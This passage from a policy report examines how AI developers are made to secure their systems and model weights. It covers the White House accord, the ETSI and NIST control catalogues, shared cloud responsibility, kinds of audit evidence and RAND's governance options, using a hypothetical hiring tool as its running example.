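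Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits starting in 2028. Unlike publication alone, an audit can reveal a gap between what a company promises and what it does. But if the auditor checks a company only against its own framework, a company that promises little can pass easily.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Its signatories only partly overlap with those of the European Code, since Meta signed the accord but not the Code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed only the Code.

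Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, require controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that fits the break-in at Hugging Face. None of the four clauses mentions theft of a model's weights.

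The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to develop shared standards at regular meetings. Until they do, two companies could pass audits that tested different things. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Later federal steps have not filled these gaps. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes a June presidential order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. A developer that declined to take part could still release its model, and examining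 a finished model reveals little about how well its developer protects the weights.

### Mandatory levels or disclosure

Disclosure works best when readers can act on what they learn. Someone who learns that a bank stores passwords badly can switch banks. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to leave over poorly protected weights, because a theft would mostly hurt other people. Those people can read the developer's security framework, but they cannot make it spend more on security. A mandatory level of security protects them without requiring them to bargain with the developer.

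Laws like SB 53 also give developers a reason to be vague. "We restrict access to model weights" is a safer promise than "no more than 50 people can read the weights", because a single careless approval would break the second, even though outsiders could learn far more from it.

One argument for flexibility is that little is known about the highest security levels. RAND's experts disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5, and a legislature that made either compulsory now could slow research for years with measures that might not stop a state attacker. Smaller developers would struggle most with the fixed costs, and governments would have to compete with AI companies for the few people qualified to inspect these measures. Publishing a framework costs less, and it lets researchers and legislators see which practices are common before legislators require any.

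The European Code uses confidential reports, which can include details that a public framework has to leave out because they would help thieves. It sets a minimum level of attacker that developers should be able to stop, but gives them considerable freedom in how to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter could also influence expectations outside Europe.

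An American legislature could require developers to defend against at least the attackers the Code specifies, without adopting the rest of the Code. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures up to SL3, so the evidence already supports requiring protection against professional criminals and insiders. Requiring outside testing would also be useful, because the Code lets developers judge whether their own expertise is sufficient. For the few models that a state would go to great lengths to steal, a regulator could set stricter requirements case by case until there is a tested standard.

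## Control catalogues, shared responsibility and outside checks

Laws that require "appropriate" or "adequate" security leave engineers to work out which settings, accounts and tests will satisfy them. Control catalogues help by providing a numbered list of measures that a company can assign to its staff and an outsider can check. Developers in Europe and the United States now have several catalogues written for AI, though only some are finished.

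### From a duty to a setting

The developer of the hiring tool can get from Article 15 of the AI Act to a setting on one server in five steps.

1. The law sets the aim. Outsiders must not be able to change the tool's rankings.
2. A standard divides the aim into provisions. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, requires companies to review their access controls and find suitable measures to secure their APIs, models, data and pipelines.
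3. A more technical catalogue adds detail. NIST's SP 800-53 has a control for least privilege, and NIST (2026) suggests how to apply it to AI: give the training pipeline, the inference service and the monitoring programs separate identities, and limit each to the data and computing it needs.
4. The company chooses a setting. The account that opens CVs can read one storage folder, and it cannot change the scoring instructions.
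5. The company keeps evidence, such as a list of the account's permissions and the record of a test in which the account tried to change the instructions and failed.

Anyone with access to the system can check whether that account can write to the database, but "appropriate" is too vague to check. The catalogues help only as far as the third step. The company still needs its own list of attack routes, because it could restrict this account perfectly and overlook another with the same permissions.

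### ETSI's standard and the British code

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, grew out of a code written by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a 2024 consultation endorsed the plan. The code is voluntary, but a business that adopts it must meet the provisions marked as required, according to National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. ETSI also drew on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK.

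ETSI first published its version as a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 items that companies can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard of December 2025 also has 13 principles and 72 provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain a requirement, worded "shall", and the other 23 only make recommendations. Together, the provisions cover a system's whole life, from staff training to the deletion of old models.

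One of the 13 principles concerns infrastructure. Its six provisions cover access controls, protection against attacks through APIs, separate environments for development, a public policy for reporting flaws, plans for incidents and recovery, and contracts with cloud companies. No provision mentions accelerators, firmware, containers or a cap on outbound data. Only one sentence covers model weights, and it requires "proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential.

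The ETSI standard is weakest on outside checks. It requires a company to investigate an outside provider before working with it. But it only recommends that companies hire independent security testers, write cloud contracts that support the standard, and obtain assurance that outside parties can handle the risks they are responsible for. A developer could therefore meet every requirement without having an outsider test its system.

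The standard has no security levels either. Companies that run AI systems choose controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk. That works for the garden shop, which would bear much of the harm from a break-in. A frontier developer that chooses controls this way may overlook most of the harm from a theft, because it would fall mainly on other people.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). The document also refers to a companion guide with examples and a specification for assessing conformance. The Estonian catalogue entry, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, which suggests that following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate standard, prEN 18282, is planned to provide that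 presumption.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds AI-related advice to these outcomes and ranks each one from 1 (most urgent) to 3 for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For example, knowing which services the company depends on ranks 1 for securing AI systems, 2 for using AI for defence, and 3 for resisting attackers who use AI.

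The profile covers machine-learning infrastructure and supply chains, but it describes desired results more than specific settings. It can help a security chief decide what to work on first, though Megas and colleagues acknowledge that its rankings are subjective and a company's own priorities may differ.

The overlays are closer to what an engineer needs. SP 800-53 comes with baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems rated low, moderate or high under FIPS 199. An overlay adjusts a baseline for one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

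NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI fits the hiring tool closely. One of its two examples is a system that scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed, running on the company's own machines or a third party's cloud. NIST works through 11 controls and lists 48 more that it might include. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, including one that protects against attackers who extract training data through the system's answers.

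The outline assumes that AI systems are rated moderate, but the hiring tool was rated high because corrupted rankings might go unnoticed for months. Its developer would need to start from the stricter high baseline and work out for itself how the AI advice changes. NIST says it will revisit the assumption.

Both projects are unfinished. NIST first aimed to publish an overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to June 2026. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The page has a new title because a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

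| Catalogue | Who it is for | Size | Treatment of infrastructure | How it scales to risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British code | Anyone who makes or runs AI systems | 13 principles | One principle | Some provisions required, others optional | In use, voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same, except for research systems that nobody will deploy | 13 principles, 72 provisions | One principle with six provisions | The company's own risk tolerance | Finished December 2025 |
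| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do | 106 outcomes | Included, but in general terms | Three priority levels | Preliminary draft |
| NIST overlays | Organisations that already have a security programme | 11 worked controls so far | Relies on the SP 800-53 baseline | Assumes moderate impact | Outline of the first overlay |

None of these catalogues is enough for a frontier data centre, but more specialised ones are on the way. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 overlay, and a framework for data-centre security from CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards.

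A small developer should probably start with EN 304 223, because it is finished, free and only 16 pages long. The developer can then take specific measures for its servers from the SP 800-53 baseline.

### When someone else owns the machines

Most developers rent their infrastructure and cannot carry out every security measure themselves. Cloud companies use a shared responsibility model, in which the provider and the customer each secure the layers they control. Which layers those are depends on what the customer rents.

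- With a rented virtual machine, the host secures the building, the hardware, the firmware and the hypervisor. The customer secures the operating system and everything that runs on it.
- With a managed platform, the host also takes over the operating system and usually the serving software. The customer keeps its application, its data and its permissions.
- With a model behind an API, the host runs the model too. The customer still has to guard its keys, choose what goes into the prompts and limit what the model's answers can trigger.

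The customer never hands over everything. If an employee publishes an API key, the host's locks and firmware updates make no difference.

The model works badly when each side assumes the other has covered something. A host may offer error-correcting memory but leave it off, while the customer assumes it is on. The ETSI standard doesn't settle who is responsible in such cases, because none of its five stakeholder groups clearly includes a company that only rents out machines. The host's duties to the customer therefore come mainly from their contract.

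Article 25 of the AI Act partly helps developers with that contract. Anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its developer on the information, technical access and other assistance the developer needs to comply with the Act. A rented server plausibly counts as a service, although no court has ruled on this. The hiring company could use the article to ask its host which customers share its hardware, how quickly the host installs firmware updates and when it reports a breach.

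Article 25 still lets suppliers protect their trade secrets. It also exempts people who publish free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, so the hiring company cannot demand help from the volunteers behind its serving software. The Act's list of fines, as adopted in 2024, doesn't mention suppliers who breach Article 25, so any penalty depends on national law. A company of ten people has little bargaining power against a large cloud provider, which will normally offer its standard terms. Such a company will often do better comparing hosts' terms before signing than negotiating afterwards.

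### A responsibility table for the hiring tool

The hiring company can prevent most misunderstandings by writing down who does what. The table below assumes that the company rents a virtual machine with its own GPU.

| Task | Who acts | Who checks | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The host updates firmware and the hypervisor; the company updates the operating system, GPU driver, serving software and packages | The company's security lead, every week | The host's update notices; dated scans of installed versions |
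| Keys | The company creates, restricts and revokes them; the host runs the vault that stores them | An engineer who did not create the keys, every month | A list with each key's owner, permissions and last use; proof of each revocation |
| Logs | The host records access to the cloud account; the company records use of the tool and changes to the scoring instructions | Someone who cannot edit or delete the logs | Copies in a separate account; notes on how staff resolved each alert |
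| Isolation | The host separates customers and sets the IOMMU and error-correcting memory; the company opens CVs in separate virtual machines | An outside tester, every year and after major changes | Contract terms; attestation reports where available; the test report |
| Model files | The company hashes and signs them, and its server refuses files that do not match | A second person who approves each release | The signed list of hashes; a record of every file the server loads |
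| Incident notice | The host warns the company; the company warns employers and, where the law requires it, authorities | Both sides, in a yearly exercise | Deadlines in the contract; a tested contact list; notes from the exercise |

The person who checks should never be the person who did the work. In a small firm, two colleagues can check each other's tasks.

The hiring company should ask for a warning within, say, 24 hours of the host suspecting a breach. A host that has to report only "confirmed" breaches can spend a week confirming one. Notion's customers, for example, heard about the Fireworks AI breach only after 16 days. Early warnings will include some false alarms, but the hiring company can replace its keys in an hour.

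The company must also update the table when it changes suppliers. If it moves to a managed platform, the host will take over the serving software, and a row that still names a company engineer will give false comfort.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The hiring company cannot inspect the host's data centre, so it has to judge the host by the evidence it can get. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

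| Evidence | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's word | The supplier has made a promise, which a customer may be able to enforce if it is in the contract | Whether the supplier keeps the promise, or even knows that it has broken it |
| A certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001 | An auditor found a working system for managing security within a stated scope | Services outside the scope; how hard any one server is to break into |
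| A detailed audit report | An auditor examined named controls and, in the better reports, samples of how they worked over several months | Attacks that the controls were not designed for; whatever was not in the samples |
| A penetration test | Skilled people did or did not get in, with the time and access they had | Routes outside the agreed scope; changes made after the test |
| Planted secrets | Somebody who should not have seen a secret has used it | Thieves who copy data without using it; where the leak was, unless each secret took one known route |
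| Hardware attestation | A particular chip is running particular firmware and software | Mistakes in approved code; the staff and the building; attackers who have stolen the signing keys |

The order reflects how hard the evidence is to get wrong or fake. A host can make a promise in good faith without knowing that someone has broken in, as the hosts in the Dragos experiment did. A certificate or audit adds a second reviewer, but auditors mostly look at documents and settings. A penetration tester has to actually break in. Attestation goes further by replacing human opinion with a signature that the customer can verify every time the machine starts.

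An attestation report is strong evidence, but it doesn't show whether the host vets its technicians, which an audit report may cover. The company should therefore choose evidence that suits each row of its responsibility table. It would want attestation or a penetration test for isolation, while an audit report is usually the best it can get for vetting and incident plans.

Customers often misread certificates. A cloud company may hold one for its main platform and launch an AI service that the certificate doesn't cover, so the first thing to read is the scope. Audit reports also commonly list controls that customers must operate themselves. A customer who skips that list may believe the auditor has checked those controls.

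A company needs many planted keys to have a good chance of catching a thief. Suppose a thief copies every prompt and tries 2% of the keys found there. If the company has planted 100 keys, there is an 87% chance that the thief tries at least one (1 − 0.98^100). With ten keys, the chance falls to 18%. If the thief has access for only one week, and two planted keys pass through in that time, the chance is 4%.

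### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health regulation

A responsibility table and good evidence help a company that wants to be secure, but other industries have also had to deal with companies that would rather save the money. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

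The researchers found four elements that the systems need:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the system
- security requirements that companies can follow
- ways to verify compliance, such as audits and mandatory reports
- penalties for companies that do not comply, or benefits that they can lose.

When one element was poorly developed, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The paper also recommends matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the companies in writing them.

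A control catalogue such as EN 304 223 only sets requirements, so even an excellent one could change little if nobody verifies compliance or penalises companies that ignore it. The White House accord includes outside auditors but sets no common security requirements for them to check. Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements backed by fines, but developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

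Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI developers and rate each by judgement.

| Option | Who checks, and how | Main sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | A new federal institute, with inspections and its own penetration tests | Penalties; suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | An outside assessor, with regular scans and audits | Loss of the authorisation | Medium | Medium |
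| Certification by an industry body | An outside assessor; a committee reviews the results | Loss of the certificate; publicity | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No common check | None | Low | Low |

The study does not recommend one option for every situation. It suggests that government-led systems and strict standards may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that a lighter system may be enough if they see the risks as more moderate. The second option reaches only developers that want federal contracts, so a company could avoid it by giving up those sales.

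The case for mandatory standards looks strongest for models whose theft could harm thousands of organisations. These standards would require developers to undergo government penetration tests, which would be optional under self-regulation. They are also the only option that explicitly aims to stop state attackers. But the ratings are informed guesses, because none of the four options exists for AI in this form. The comparison with older industries is also imperfect. A nuclear inspector can notice missing material, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors of AI developers would have to rely more on penetration tests and records of outbound data.

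### Small developers and box-ticking

Outside checks cost small companies proportionally more. A hypothetical €40,000 audit would take 4% of the annual turnover of a company that brings in €1 million, but 0.004% for one that brings in €1 billion. Rules that ignore this difference could drive small firms out of the market and leave customers with fewer hosts and developers to choose from. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could create such barriers for small firms.

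Much of the cost comes from repetition. If 5,000 customers each spend two days examining the same host, they use 10,000 working days to reach roughly the same answer. One thorough audit, shared with all of them, would be cheaper and probably better. Each customer would then need to check only its own half of the responsibility table. Regulators can match the checks to the possible harm. The garden shop doesn't need an auditor, the hiring company could reasonably pay for a penetration test once a year, and a frontier developer should expect several teams of testers to try to steal its weights.

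The charge of box-ticking is more serious, because it applies to companies of every size. Many of ETSI's provisions call for documents, such as a training programme, a disclosure policy, an inventory or an incident plan. A company could write all of these in a month without changing a server setting. An auditor judging whether the protection of weights is "proportionate" could accept almost anything.

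In the five months before LiteLLM's breach in October 2026, a tester who tried old leaked keys could at any time have found the one that let the attacker in. But a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the approval rule that the company had relaxed only in the week of the breach. An automatic alert to someone outside the release team would have had a better chance of catching the change.

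The worry that audits become box-ticking therefore applies strongly to paper audits, but only weakly to tests in which hired outsiders try to break in. Companies should ask auditors to test controls as well as read about them, because a company can pass such a test only if the control works. For example, auditors can restore a backup, try to log in with a former employee's account, or load an altered model file to see whether the server refuses it.

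The remaining problem is that the company usually chooses and pays its tester, who may want to be hired again. The hiring tool's 200 customers could avoid this by each paying €150 a year towards a tester of their own. That would raise €30,000 a year, and the tester would report to the people who depend on the result.
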